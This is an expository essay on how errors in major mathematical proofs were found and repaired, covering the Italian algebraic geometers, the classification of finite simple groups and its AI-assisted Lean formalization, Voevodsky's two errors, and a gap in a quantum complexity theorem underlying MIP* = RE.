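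Outsiders became sceptical only gradually. Some papers were so hard to read that people ignored them, so their errors could survive. Mumford's example is Ugo Morin's published proof that every smooth cubic fourfold is rational. A cubic fourfold is a four-dimensional shape with an equation of degree 3, and it is rational if four free parameters describe nearly all of it. Mumford and Joe Harris saw at once that the paper must be wrong, and a student of Harris's found the error. At the 1954 congress in Amsterdam, André Weil and Pierre Samuel criticised Severi publicly, interrupting his talk so often that he couldn't finish it.

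### New foundations

By then Bartel van der Waerden, Oscar Zariski and Weil had spent years rebuilding the subject on commutative algebra, the theory of systems in which we can add and multiply much as we do with polynomials. They wanted to replace geometrical intuition with definitions that anyone could check. In the example of the line and parabola, substituting $y=0$ into $y=x^2$ gives $x^2=0$, whose only solution is $x=0$, so the curves meet only at the origin. But if we treat $x^2$ as zero without treating $x$ as zero, every polynomial in $x$ reduces to the form $a+bx$. This form has two coefficients, so we count the intersection twice, and from the double count we can tell that the curves touch there.

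Around 1960 Alexander Grothendieck went further with his theory of schemes, in which the origin together with the expressions $a+bx$ is a geometrical object distinct from an ordinary point. This made it possible to define Enriques's infinitely close curves precisely. Grothendieck also proved that spaces parametrising families of curves exist, and Mumford used this theory in the algebraic proof he published in 1966, 62 years after Enriques's first attempt.

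Much of the school's other work also turned out to be right. Kunihiko Kodaira in the United States and Igor Shafarevich's seminar in Moscow reestablished the classification of surfaces in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s William Fulton and Robert MacPherson made the old methods of counting intersections rigorous. Some of the Italians' arguments translated almost directly into modern language, but others, including the classification, needed essentially new ideas, according to the MathOverflow question *italian school of algebraic geometry and rigorous proofs*. In a 1994 e-mail titled *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, Mumford wrote that people were still occasionally searching the old papers for correct results.

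In the same e-mail he called Castelnuovo "totally rigorous" and wrote that, as far as he knew, Enriques had never published anything false. He blamed Severi for destroying the school and described Severi's books of the 1930s and 1940s as "full of garbage". He had once assumed that the Italians were irrevocably stuck, but in 2011 he credited Enriques with a nearly complete proof of the fundamental theorem. De Toffoli and Fontanari judge the community more severely because it accepted one faulty proof after another of a central theorem.

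Weil defended the Italians even though he had helped to replace their methods. Brigaglia's *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools* opens with a passage from *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* (1946) in which Weil argues that strict standards of rigour can do great harm when mathematicians are opening up a vast new field.

The record supports Weil's defence for Castelnuovo and largely for Enriques. Enriques's flawed proofs mostly had true conclusions, which *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests is usual. The defence is much less convincing for Severi's later work. Enriques could be overconfident, and he called his 1936 argument "fully rigorous". But in his last book, which Castelnuovo edited after Enriques died, he warned readers which results were less certain. Severi presented guesses as theorems, and readers had reason to believe him because his early work had been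 good.

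## The classification of finite simple groups: announced before it was complete

Severi's readers could at least look up his proofs and find fault with them. Mathematicians began to rely on the classification of finite simple groups in the early 1980s, although nobody published a proof of one of its main cases until 2004.

### What the theorem lists

A group is a collection of symmetries in which doing one after another always gives a symmetry in the collection, and each symmetry has one in the collection that undoes it. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. We break a group down by dividing it by a normal subgroup, which is a certain kind of group inside it. The only normal subgroups of a simple group are itself and the one that contains only the identity, the symmetry that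 moves nothing. The cube's group breaks down into simple groups with 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements, while the 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron already form a simple group.

According to the theorem, every finite simple group is one of these:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group, which consists of half of all the rearrangements of five or more objects
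- a group of Lie type, from one of sixteen infinite families, most of them built from matrices over a finite number system
- one of 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family, the smallest with 7,920 elements and the largest, the Monster, with about $8\times10^{53}$.

The hard part is proving that the list is complete. Group theorists reasoned much as Kempe had about maps. They supposed that some simple group was not on the list, took the smallest such group, and tried to show that it was on the list after all. Any simple group that arises inside it is smaller, so it is already on the list.

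In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed starting the classification by identifying simple groups from the centralizers of their involutions. An involution is an element that cancels itself out when applied twice, and its centralizer consists of all the elements that commute with it. In a 255-page paper published in 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group that is not cyclic has an even number of elements and therefore contains an involution. Others then had to work through the possible centralizers.

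Their work split into four broad cases. Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, calls them small odd, large odd, small even and large even, after the matrix groups they resemble. "Odd" and "even" describe the size of the number system, while "small" and "large" describe the size of the matrices. Different people worked on different parts, and their papers relied on one another. The usual estimate for the whole proof is 15,000 pages by about a hundred authors, though Scientific American reported in 2015 that some estimates were closer to 10,000 pages.

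### Mason's manuscript

Quasithin groups are the small even case. Group theorists cannot assume that an unknown simple group consists of matrices, so they define its size through its 2-local subgroups. Each 2-local subgroup consists of the elements that preserve some subgroup whose number of elements is a power of 2. In a quasithin group, no 2-local subgroup contains three independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order. The methods for large groups depend on having enough such elements, so quasithin groups needed different methods.

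The project's leader, Daniel Gorenstein, told the 1978 International Congress of Mathematicians that the classification was nearing its end. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Gorenstein (1978) admitted that one does not normally announce theorems as "almost proved". He expected the proof to fill at least 5,000 journal pages, perhaps 80% of which existed in print or as preprints.

In about 1980 Geoffrey Mason announced that he had classified the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher, another leading figure in the project, thought the whole classification was finished by that summer, though he noted in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that at least another thousand pages had yet to appear in print. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, apparently believing that Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups.

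Mason never published his proof. Aschbacher (1998), in *Quasithin Groups*, explains that a few people had received a large manuscript slowly, section by section. They did not realise until the 1990s that it was incomplete. Aschbacher wrote a treatment that started where the manuscript stopped and assumed Mason's stated results. But even the part that Mason had covered appeared to lack some lemmas. Aschbacher had read the manuscript only superficially, and believed that Mason could turn it into a proof with enough work. By then Mason was working on moonshine, a connection between the Monster and number theory, and had no interest in finishing.

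In January 1996 Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again with a more general classification. They outlined it in the paper *Quasithin Groups* (1998) and published the full proof in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages.

By 2001 an outsider could have learned of the gap from a reference list. Solomon (2001), in *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups*, listed Mason's work as an "unpublished typescript" and Aschbacher and Smith's as "to appear". Solomon (2018) recalls in an *Afterword* that the number theorist Serge Lang read the article and telephoned to chide him for a prediction about the new proof's publication. Most people who cited the classification needed only the list of simple groups and had no reason to look up who had proved which case.

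Journal referees could not have found a gap in a paper that its author never published. Using the theorem did not test it either, because a typical application checks that each group on the list has some property. If a group were missing from the list, the check would still succeed, but the conclusion might be false for that group. The better evidence that the list was complete was that mathematicians had found 21 sporadic groups between 1965 and 1975 and then no more.

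Aschbacher and Smith's proof added no group to the list, so the dependent results needed no changes. In a 2004 survey, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that people had found other gaps over the previous twenty years but had closed most of them quickly. He called only the quasithin gap serious. Koichiro Harada and Solomon later handled another case that the proof had omitted. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that omission as evidence of how hard the proof is to check.

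### Results that use the list

Aschbacher's survey also describes how group theorists use the classification. They reduce a problem about all finite groups to one about simple groups, then solve it using what they know about the groups on the list. He wrote that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open.

Aschbacher (1979) expected the classification to settle an old question about groups of rearrangements that can move any $k$ objects, in order, to any $k$ places. The group of all rearrangements can do this, and so can the alternating group if there are at least $k+2$ objects. Using the classification, group theorists could show that only four other groups can do this for $k=4$, all of them sporadic, and that none can for $k=6$.

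Number theorists also use the classification. In 1981 Burton Fein, William Kantor and Murray Schacher proved that whenever we enlarge a number field, infinitely many of the division algebras over it, which Brauer, Hasse and Noether had studied, become matrix algebras. Their proof starts with a group of rearrangements that can move any object to any other object's place. Camille Jordan had shown in 1872, by counting, that some element of such a group moves every object. Fein, Kantor and Schacher needed an element that also returns every object to its starting place after a prime-power number of repetitions, and they used the classification to prove that one exists.

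In computing, the best-known use of the classification is in László Babai's analysis of his 2015 algorithm for deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. On networks with $n$ points, the algorithm's running time is at most about $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for a constant $c$, far less than earlier methods guaranteed.

Authors commonly say when a proof uses the classification, often by putting "CFSG" beside the theorem. Such labels would have made it much easier to find the results that relied on Severi's finiteness assumption. But they work only if later authors copy them, and someone who cites Babai's running time without discussing its proof may not mention group theory at all.

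Other mathematicians look for proofs that avoid the classification. László Pyber reworked Babai's analysis without it in 2016, and the algorithm's running time kept the same general form. The classification also proved unnecessary for a conjecture of Leonard Carlitz, which says that a polynomial over a finite field with an odd number of elements must have odd degree if it rearranges the elements of infinitely many larger fields built from that one. The polynomial $x^2$, for example, doesn't rearrange the elements of these fields, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same square. Michael Fried, Robert Guralnick and Jan Saxl proved the conjecture in 1993 using the classification, and Hendrik Lenstra soon found an elementary proof of a stronger statement.

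There are reasons other than doubt to look for proofs that avoid the classification. *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018), a post on a computing-theory blog, disclaims any doubt about the theorem but still asks about proofs that rely on it. A proof that avoids the classification may explain more, since checking every simple group can show that a statement is true without giving a common reason for it.

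### The second-generation proof

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began rewriting the classification in the early 1980s, before anyone had finished the original. They wanted to put the proof in one series of books and assume only a short list of results. Some of the original papers cited others that had never been published, and some "well-known" results had no published proof.

The authors have to keep track of dependence more strictly than anyone else, because a proof of the classification cannot use results that rely on it. Solomon gives the example of a statement about groups whose largest subgroups of $p$-power size are commutative, which would help with one of the remaining cases. Ramón Flores and Richard Foote have proved a more general theorem, but their proof uses the classification. Solomon writes that "we are not permitted to quote" the theorem, so his team needs another proof.

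Gorenstein died in 1992. The first six volumes appeared between 1994 and 2005, and the seventh in 2018. At that point Solomon expected twelve in all and hoped to finish by 2023. In August 2026, Nie and colleagues described the project as ongoing.

A second proof protects less against errors where it borrows from the first. The new series will cite Aschbacher and Smith's volumes for the quasithin groups instead of proving that case again, so an error there would damage both proofs. The series' authors have rebuilt the argument in other cases, which gives them a better chance of noticing mistakes, although several of them also worked on the original.

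### Axiom's machine-checked proof

In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof and suggested making it a standard challenge for AI. Nie and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, used AI to formalise several major components, including Feit and Thompson's theorem, in about seven months. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the whole classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which is about 43.1 million lines long.

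*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the formal proof follows the original one. Lean's kernel checked every step. Most of the problems Axiom found in the literature were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but it counted 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies unbalanced groups. Every finite group $G$ has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written $O(G)$. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines $G$ as unbalanced if it contains an involution whose centralizer $C$ has $O(C)$ not contained in $O(G)$.

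The alternating group on seven objects is an example. Let $t$ swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap 3 and 4. The two ways of cycling objects 5, 6 and 7 commute with $t$ and, together with the identity, form the three-element group $O(C)$. But the whole group $G$ is simple and has an even number of elements, so $O(G)$ contains only the identity.

John Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem appeared in 1986, three years after Gorenstein's announcement. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the proof relied on a closure property that fails for $\mathrm{PSL}_2(49)$, a matrix group with 58,800 elements. The theorem is true, but the proof contained a false statement, which is worse than a missing explanation. Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon on a replacement argument, which builds on Solomon's work from 1976 and includes a new theorem.

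So for about forty years, results that relied on the classification also relied on a flawed proof, even after Aschbacher and Smith closed the quasithin gap. Axiom's proof restores the support for those results, which don't need to change. It does not check the rest of their proofs, which often use detailed facts about individual simple groups as well as the list of those groups.

### The 5,600 lines that people still need to read

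Someone has to check that the formal list contains the groups mathematicians mean, even though nobody has to read 43 million lines to trust the logic. The file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of all the sporadic groups. They belong to Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and maintain under plans reviewed by people. In November 2026 the post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully.

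A proof is itself evidence that the definitions are right, and the author considers it by far the strongest evidence available. Suppose someone defined the smallest sporadic group using two rearrangements of eleven objects, and one of them contained a typing error. The two would probably generate a much larger group. The real sporadic group would then be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and a sound checker could not accept a proof of it.

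This argument works only for errors that leave a group out. If a definition were too broad, the formal list could include extra groups, which would make the theorem easier to prove. In an extreme case, a definition that admitted every simple group would make the classification trivial. People can look for such errors by reading the definitions or proving that each one gives a simple group of the right size.

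Gerald Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) independently constructs eight of the infinite families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. A Lean proof that these groups match Tau Ceti's would test Tau Ceti's definitions against a source other than the classification proof. The other eleven sporadic groups, including the Monster, would still need separate checks.

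## Voevodsky's two errors: a counterexample that was not believed

Group theorists who learned of the quasithin gap knew exactly what was missing, but Vladimir Voevodsky, a Russian mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, took years to recognize two errors of his own. He found the first after other mathematicians had relied on the work containing it for about six years. He did not accept the second until fifteen years after someone else published a counterexample. He described both in a talk, *Univalent Foundations* (2014), and in an essay that summer, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, to explain why he wanted computers to check proofs.

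### The lemma on presheaves with transfers

In topology, the cohomology of a space is a collection of groups that record features such as holes. Motivic cohomology does something similar for the shapes that polynomial equations define. In 1987 Alexander Beilinson, Robert MacPherson and Vadim Schechtman conjectured that it exists, but for some years the subject lacked firm foundations. Spencer Bloch had published a promising approach in 1986, but Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. In 1993 Bloch made public a new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by using a paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93, "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers".

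A presheaf $F$ assigns a group $F(X)$ to each shape $X$ and lets us restrict elements of the group to any open part of $X$. For example, $F(X)$ could be the functions on $X$ that are never zero, under multiplication. This presheaf also has transfers, which means that it works for maps that send each point of $X$ to several points of $Y$. We can turn a function on $Y$ into one on $X$ by multiplying its values at those points. The presheaf is also homotopy invariant, which means that adding a free coordinate $t$ to $X$ doesn't change the group. A function that is never zero can't depend on $t$, because a nonconstant polynomial in $t$ has a zero somewhere.

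Geometers usually want a sheaf, which is a presheaf whose elements glue together: if elements on the parts of $X$ agree wherever the parts overlap, they come from exactly one element on $X$. The standard way to turn a presheaf into a sheaf might destroy homotopy invariance. Voevodsky's main theorem was that if a homotopy invariant presheaf has transfers, the resulting sheaf is still homotopy invariant, and so is its cohomology, at least over perfect fields, which include the rationals and all finite fields.

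The faulty lemma was a step towards this theorem. Let $S$ be what we see of a smooth shape when we zoom in on finitely many of its points, and suppose that two open sets $U$ and $V$ cover $S$. According to the lemma, the sequence

$$0\to F(S)\to F(U)\oplus F(V)\to F(U\cap V)\to 0$$

is exact. In other words, elements on $U$ and $V$ that agree on the overlap come from exactly one element on $S$, and we can build every element on the overlap from one on $U$ and one on $V$. Suppose that $S$ is a line near the points 0 and 1, that $U$ leaves out 1, and that $V$ leaves out 0. The function $x(x-1)$ is never zero on the overlap. It is the product of $x-1$, which is never zero on $U$, and $x$, which is never zero on $V$.

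Voevodsky had claimed this for every choice of $U$ and $V$. Mazza, Voevodsky and Weibel (2006), in *Lecture Notes on Motivic Cohomology*, prove it only after replacing $U$ with a smaller open set that still covers $S$ together with $V$. They shrink $U$ to make it affine, meaning it is the whole solution set of some polynomial equations in ordinary coordinates. A plane without one point is not affine, but a plane without a line is. For example, if $S$ is a plane near two points $p$ and $q$, and $U$ leaves out only $q$, we can make $U$ affine by removing a whole line through $q$ that misses $p$.

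The weaker lemma is enough because the next step of the proof repeatedly shrinks the open sets anyway. That step divides the chosen points into two groups and shrinks $U$ and $V$ toward one group each, so shrinking $U$ a little more at each stage does no harm. It then follows by induction on the number of points that turning $F$ into a sheaf leaves $F(S)$ unchanged.

Much depended on the main theorem. Mazza and colleagues call it crucial to constructing a category of motives, the setting in which they prove the basic properties of motivic cohomology. *Cohomology of presheaves with oriented weak transfers* (2014) calls the result foundational in Voevodsky's theory. He won a Fields Medal in 2002 for motivic cohomology and for using it to prove the Milnor conjecture, which relates two ways of attaching groups to a field. Voevodsky said that the weaker lemma was enough for all applications, so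 the dependent results survived.

From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky discovered it in 1999–2000, while giving a series of lectures in Princeton at which Pierre Deligne, a leading algebraic geometer, took notes and checked every step. Even so, the false lemma is in the version that appeared in a book in 2000, according to a warning on the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky. The correction appeared in print six years later.

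### Strict groupoids and the sphere

The second error was older. Alexander Grothendieck had proposed describing any space, up to continuous deformation, by an ∞-groupoid. This consists of the points of the space, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. We can join paths end to end under either weak or strict rules. Under weak rules, laws such as associativity hold only up to a deformation, so we have to keep track of the deformations. Under strict rules the laws hold exactly, which is much simpler.

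In *∞-groupoids and homotopy types* (1991), Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids describe every space, provided that paths only need inverses up to deformation. *Semi-strictification of $(\infty, n)$-categories* (2025) remarks that there would have been little point in studying weak ∞-groupoids if the claim had been right. In October 1998, Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that strict ∞-groupoids cannot describe even an ordinary sphere.

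The difficulty comes from paths that stay at one point. A deformation of such a path into itself sweeps out a closed surface, like a bubble. We can combine two of these deformations, $a$ and $b$, side by side ($a*_0b$) or one after the other ($a*_1b$). Strict rules include an exchange law:

$$(a*_0b)*_1(c*_0d)=(a*_1c)*_0(b*_1d).$$

Let $e$ be the deformation that does nothing. Then

$$a*_1b=(a*_0e)*_1(e*_0b)=(a*_1e)*_0(e*_1b)=a*_0b,$$

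$$a*_1b=(e*_0a)*_1(b*_0e)=(e*_1b)*_0(a*_1e)=b*_0a.$$

So both ways of combining are the same, and the order of $a$ and $b$ makes no difference. In a real space, we can change the order only by moving $a$ and $b$ around each other. On the sphere, moving them clockwise is not equivalent to moving them anticlockwise, and a strict groupoid cannot represent the difference.

Mathematicians already knew of this difficulty. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had shown that strict groupoids cannot describe every space if inverses must be exact, and Clemens Berger had shown that the standard way of turning strict groupoids into spaces never gives the sphere. But Kapranov and Voevodsky allowed inexact inverses and used their own construction, so neither result directly contradicted theirs.

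Simpson therefore proved the result for every construction that preserves homotopy groups, which classify the ways of mapping spheres of each dimension into a space. The sphere's second and third homotopy groups are both the integers. He showed that if a strict groupoid had these groups, we could separate the third from the second. This would give a map from the sphere to a space with only the third group, and the map would preserve that group. Such a map would correspond to a nonzero element of the sphere's third cohomology group, which is zero because the sphere has only two dimensions.

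### Why the counterexample did not settle the matter

Until the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right. They had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. This was a fair answer to Brown and Higgins, whose definition was more restrictive, but Simpson had written his proof to cover Kapranov and Voevodsky's construction.

However, Simpson had not found the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper. He concluded only that if two of its propositions were true, a later corollary was false. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, a 2005 paper, reports him as concluding that there must be an error in either their paper or his. Voevodsky gave Simpson's not having found the mistake as one of two reasons why the situation lasted so long. The other was that he and Kapranov both had strong reputations by 1998. Simpson's paper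 made other researchers doubt their theorem and stop using it, but nobody challenged them.

A correct counterexample refutes a theorem even if no one can find the faulty step in the theorem's proof. But readers have to know that the counterexample is correct. Anyone could check Heawood's map by trying to colour it, and Wang's number 16 by a short calculation. Simpson's counterexample, the sphere, is just as familiar, but his proof that no strict groupoid describes it took several pages of technical argument. Until someone found a mistake in one paper or the other, each side could suspect the other's proof.

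Kapranov and Voevodsky's style made the mistake harder to find. Their paper is 18 pages long, and Simpson had to prove one proposition that they had left to the reader. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, says Simpson failed to point to a fatal step because the subject was intricate and their proof lacked detail. Critics of the Italian geometers had faced the same difficulty.

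The evidence still favoured Simpson well before 2013. His proof was more detailed and agreed with the earlier results. *On homotopy types modelized by strict $\infty$-groupoids* (2012) also shows that inexact inverses don't help with the spaces in question, where every loop can shrink to a point. By the time Simon Henry wrote *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), mathematicians had largely accepted that Simpson was right, though as far as Henry knew it was still unclear where the mistake lay.

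Hadzihasanovic identified the fatal mistake in 2020, 22 years after Simpson's paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky had tried to describe spaces by collections of diagrams called diagrammatic sets, and then to show that these were equivalent to strict ∞-groupoids. In the first half they chose an unsuitable class of diagrams. Hadzihasanovic chose a better one and proved a version of their result. The fatal mistake is in the second half. In the proof of Lemma 3.4, they claim that a series of elementary moves, which change the bracketing or add and remove pieces that do nothing, always leads from one diagram to another. Hadzihasanovic gave a counterexample and explained in a *Category Theory* forum discussion that passing to strict groupoids creates new deformations, which such moves cannot produce.

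Simpson had suspected from the start that the problem lay in the treatment of these identities, the pieces that do nothing. He conjectured that Kapranov and Voevodsky's argument would work if the identities held only up to deformation while the other rules stayed strict. Henry proved a version of this conjecture in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), so part of the original idea survives.

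### From the errors to proof assistants

Voevodsky said the first error "got me scared". He did not think it was an accident that the seminars had missed it. In his view, a trusted author's technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct.

At about the same time, he was developing what he called 2-theories, in which a single formula could be a three-dimensional diagram. Writing the proofs carefully enough would have taken enormous effort and produced a text that was very hard to read. He wondered who would catch any mistakes he made, when even mistakes in much simpler arguments took years to find. He largely stopped his curiosity-driven research and decided that the only real long-term solution was for computers to check proofs.

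When Voevodsky looked for a practical proof assistant in about 2000, he couldn't find one. Most mathematicians considered proof assistants a waste of time, and Simpson was one of the few working on them. Voevodsky came to believe that the usual foundations of mathematics were part of the problem, because they could not directly express statements about objects like his 2-theories. From 2005 he worked on the ideas behind a replacement, called univalent foundations. Its basic objects are spaces considered up to deformation, and sets are a simple special case. By 2014 he was using a proof assistant for his own mathematics and no longer worried constantly about mistakes.

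Only the first error can have influenced Voevodsky's decision to turn to proof assistants. He made that decision about thirteen years before he accepted the second error, which he later added to his argument for using them.

Voevodsky's claim about trusted authors fits the first error well. It fits the second only partly, because Simpson did object, and other researchers took his criticism seriously enough to avoid the theorem. Voevodsky himself was the most reluctant to believe Simpson. We can't tell from two errors in one career how often mathematicians leave details unchecked. In a case from Voevodsky's own talk, Suslin found the mistake in Bloch's lemma soon after publication, even though Bloch was also a trusted author and the lemma was also technical.

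Still, mathematicians found both errors by ordinary means, one through Deligne's checking and the other through Simpson's theorem, and no important result was lost. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be* calls two errors in about 60 papers "not a bad margin" and describes the one in the motivic work as the smaller of the two.

This reply is right about the outcome, but that outcome was partly due to luck. Nobody who used the false lemma between 1993 and 1999 knew that a weaker one would be enough. Few authors can expect someone like Deligne to check every step of their work. The more usual checking, by seminars and by people who used the paper, had failed.

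A proof assistant would probably have exposed both mistakes. It would not have accepted the first argument until Voevodsky showed that $U$ was affine, which is not always true. In the second paper, it would have required a proof that the series of moves exists, and no such proof exists. But using one was not a realistic option in 1991 or 1993, since Voevodsky couldn't find a suitable proof assistant even in 2000.

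A formal version of Simpson's proof, checked by a proof assistant, could also have shortened the dispute. Kapranov and Voevodsky could no longer have suspected a slip in his reasoning, and would have had to argue that his theorem did not apply to their construction. Mathematicians can now ask for this kind of evidence. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how its author received a 12-page counterexample, found by an AI system, in July 2026. He refused to read it and asked for the whole argument in Lean. Four hours later, he was told that another AI model had formalised it.

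## A faulty lemma in quantum complexity theory and the results built on it

Mathematicians who had relied on Voevodsky's false lemma lost no results, because a weaker lemma was enough for all of them. Complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, were almost as lucky in 2020, when they learned that the proof of a 2013 theorem had a gap. Four later papers had already relied on the theorem, one building on another, and the last had just settled a famous question in pure mathematics. Its authors re-established that result within nine months of announcing it, but some of the earlier results were left without proofs.

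### Questioning provers who cannot talk to each other

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions provers who have unlimited power but may lie. The last paper in the chain, *MIP\* = RE*, by Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, gives an example with two provers. The provers claim that the points of a huge network can be divided into two groups so that at least 90% of the links run between the groups. The verifier picks a random link, then picks one of its ends at random for each prover and asks which group that point is in. Half the time, both provers get the same point. The verifier accepts if they give the same answer for the same point, or different answers for opposite ends.

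If the claim is true, the provers can pass 95% of the time. If no division does better than 60%, they can't pass more than 90% of the time, because neither knows what the other was asked. The verifier can tell these cases apart by playing repeatedly, without reading the whole division. *MIP\* = RE Redux* (Fortnow, 2020) compares the provers to suspects in separate interrogation rooms. About thirty years earlier, Fortnow, László Babai and Carsten Lund had proved that such provers can convince a verifier of anything that has a proof of exponential length. Complexity theorists call this class of problems NEXP.

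Provers who share entangled particles still can't communicate, but by measuring the particles they can coordinate their answers better than any plan made in advance would allow. In one game, each of two provers receives a random bit, and their answers must differ if both bits are 1 and agree otherwise. Without entanglement they can win at most 75% of the time, but with it they can win about 85%. A game that catches unentangled provers when they lie might therefore fail to catch entangled ones. MIP\* is the class of problems that a verifier can decide by questioning entangled provers.

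### What a low-degree test checks

In many interactive proofs, the provers have to encode a long proof as a polynomial in $m$ variables over a finite number system with $q$ elements. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on at most a fraction $d/q$ of the points. So if $q$ is much larger than $d$, changing any part of the encoded proof changes the polynomial at almost every point, and the verifier can learn a lot from its values at a few random points. This works only if the provers' answers come from a low-degree polynomial.

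The low-degree test checks whether the provers' answers are consistent with a low-degree polynomial. The verifier picks a random plane and a random point on it, asks one prover for the polynomial on that plane, and asks the other for its value at the point. The provers pass if the first prover's polynomial takes that value at the point.

Without entanglement, provers who nearly always pass the test must answer almost entirely from one low-degree polynomial. Vidick (2013), in *Three-player entangled XOR games are NP-hard to approximate*, claimed a similar result for entangled provers, who can also use their particles to pick the polynomial at random without any test detecting it. According to the theorem, they answer nearly as if they had measured their particles before hearing the question, obtained a polynomial $g$, and evaluated $g$. The theorem's bound is that if they fail the test with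 probability $\varepsilon$, their real answers differ from those of $g$ with probability at most a constant times some power of $\varepsilon$, independent of $m$.

### Four papers that used the theorem

Ito and Vidick (2012), in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*, had already handled polynomials of degree at most one in each variable and concluded that MIP\* contains NEXP. Vidick's extension to higher degrees let him work with much smaller games. He claimed that even approximating how often three entangled players can win certain games is NP-hard, which means that an efficient way to do so would also give an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

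Vidick's proof needed three provers, although the verifier questions only two of them. In *Two-player entangled games are NP-hard*, Natarajan and Vidick (2017) removed the third. They reworked the proof itself rather than using its result as a black box. They kept its three main steps, listed the few places where it used the extra prover, and showed how to avoid doing so. They also wrote a new, simpler proof of a variant of the main proposition behind consolidation, the step that contained the error. Adapting a proof usually tests it, but Vidick was adapting his own, and he and Natarajan probably gave less attention to the parts they meant to keep.

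In their next paper, *Low-degree testing for quantum states* (2018), Natarajan and Vidick asked how to check untrusted quantum devices, such as two servers on opposite sides of the world, by exchanging only ordinary messages with them. Their test, which uses the two-prover low-degree test as a subroutine, can be passed only by provers that share many entangled pairs of particles. They also claimed a result about small games for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. The paper used the low-degree theorem as a black box, though both authors knew its proof.

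In 2019 Anand Natarajan and John Wright showed that MIP\* contains NEEXP, the problems whose proofs may have doubly exponential length. They began with the two-player game from the 2017 paper, but for problems this large, the game's questions are too long for the verifier to write down. So they used the 2018 test to make the provers measure their entangled pairs in a prescribed way and generate the questions themselves. Natarajan and Wright relied on the low-degree theorem twice, once through each earlier paper, taking its statement as given both times.

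In January 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Henry Yuen, Natarajan, Vidick and Wright announced that MIP\* equals RE, the class of problems for which some computer program can confirm every "yes" answer if it runs for long enough. They reworked Natarajan and Wright's method to apply it to its own output, but they took the low-degree theorem as given.

The proof starts with a game that the provers can always win if a certain program stops within $n$ steps, and can win at most half the time otherwise. Compressing the game gives one that is no harder for the verifier but covers $2^n$ steps. Making the game refer to its own compressed version gives a single game that covers any number of steps. The provers can always win this game if the program ever stops, and can win at most half the time if it never does. No computer can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can decide for every such game whether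 the provers can always win.

This also refuted Connes's 1976 embedding conjecture, which is roughly that finite matrices can approximate certain infinite systems of operators as closely as we like. For any game, a computer can try larger and larger finite strategies, and the best chance of winning it finds will rise toward the provers' best possible chance. It can also calculate a series of falling upper limits on that chance. Tobias Fritz and, independently, Marius Junge and colleagues had shown that if Connes was right, both calculations would close in on the same number. A computer could then decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

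### The gap and its disclosure

Vidick's proof starts with two variables and adds one at a time until it reaches $m$. To add a variable, it divides the larger space into parallel slices, finds a polynomial for each slice, and pastes the polynomials together. Each stage adds error, and consolidation was supposed to bring the error back to the same fixed level after each stage so that the total would not grow with $m$.

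Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* why Vidick's argument fails. If the pasted measurement has an error above the fixed level, it must do much worse than it should on some part of the space of quantum states. Vidick applied the theorem he was proving to that part to get a better measurement there. But this application starts with a larger error and needs its own consolidation, which applies the theorem again with a still larger error. Eventually the error is too large for the theorem to apply.

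So the proof had a gap, but nobody had shown the theorem to be false. *Erratum* (2020), published that December in the same journal as Vidick's paper, left open whether the theorem was true. As with Kempe's proof, the lack of a disproof made the error harder to notice. The corresponding theorem for provers without entanglement is true, and nobody could have tested the new one by calculating the best entangled strategies for large games.

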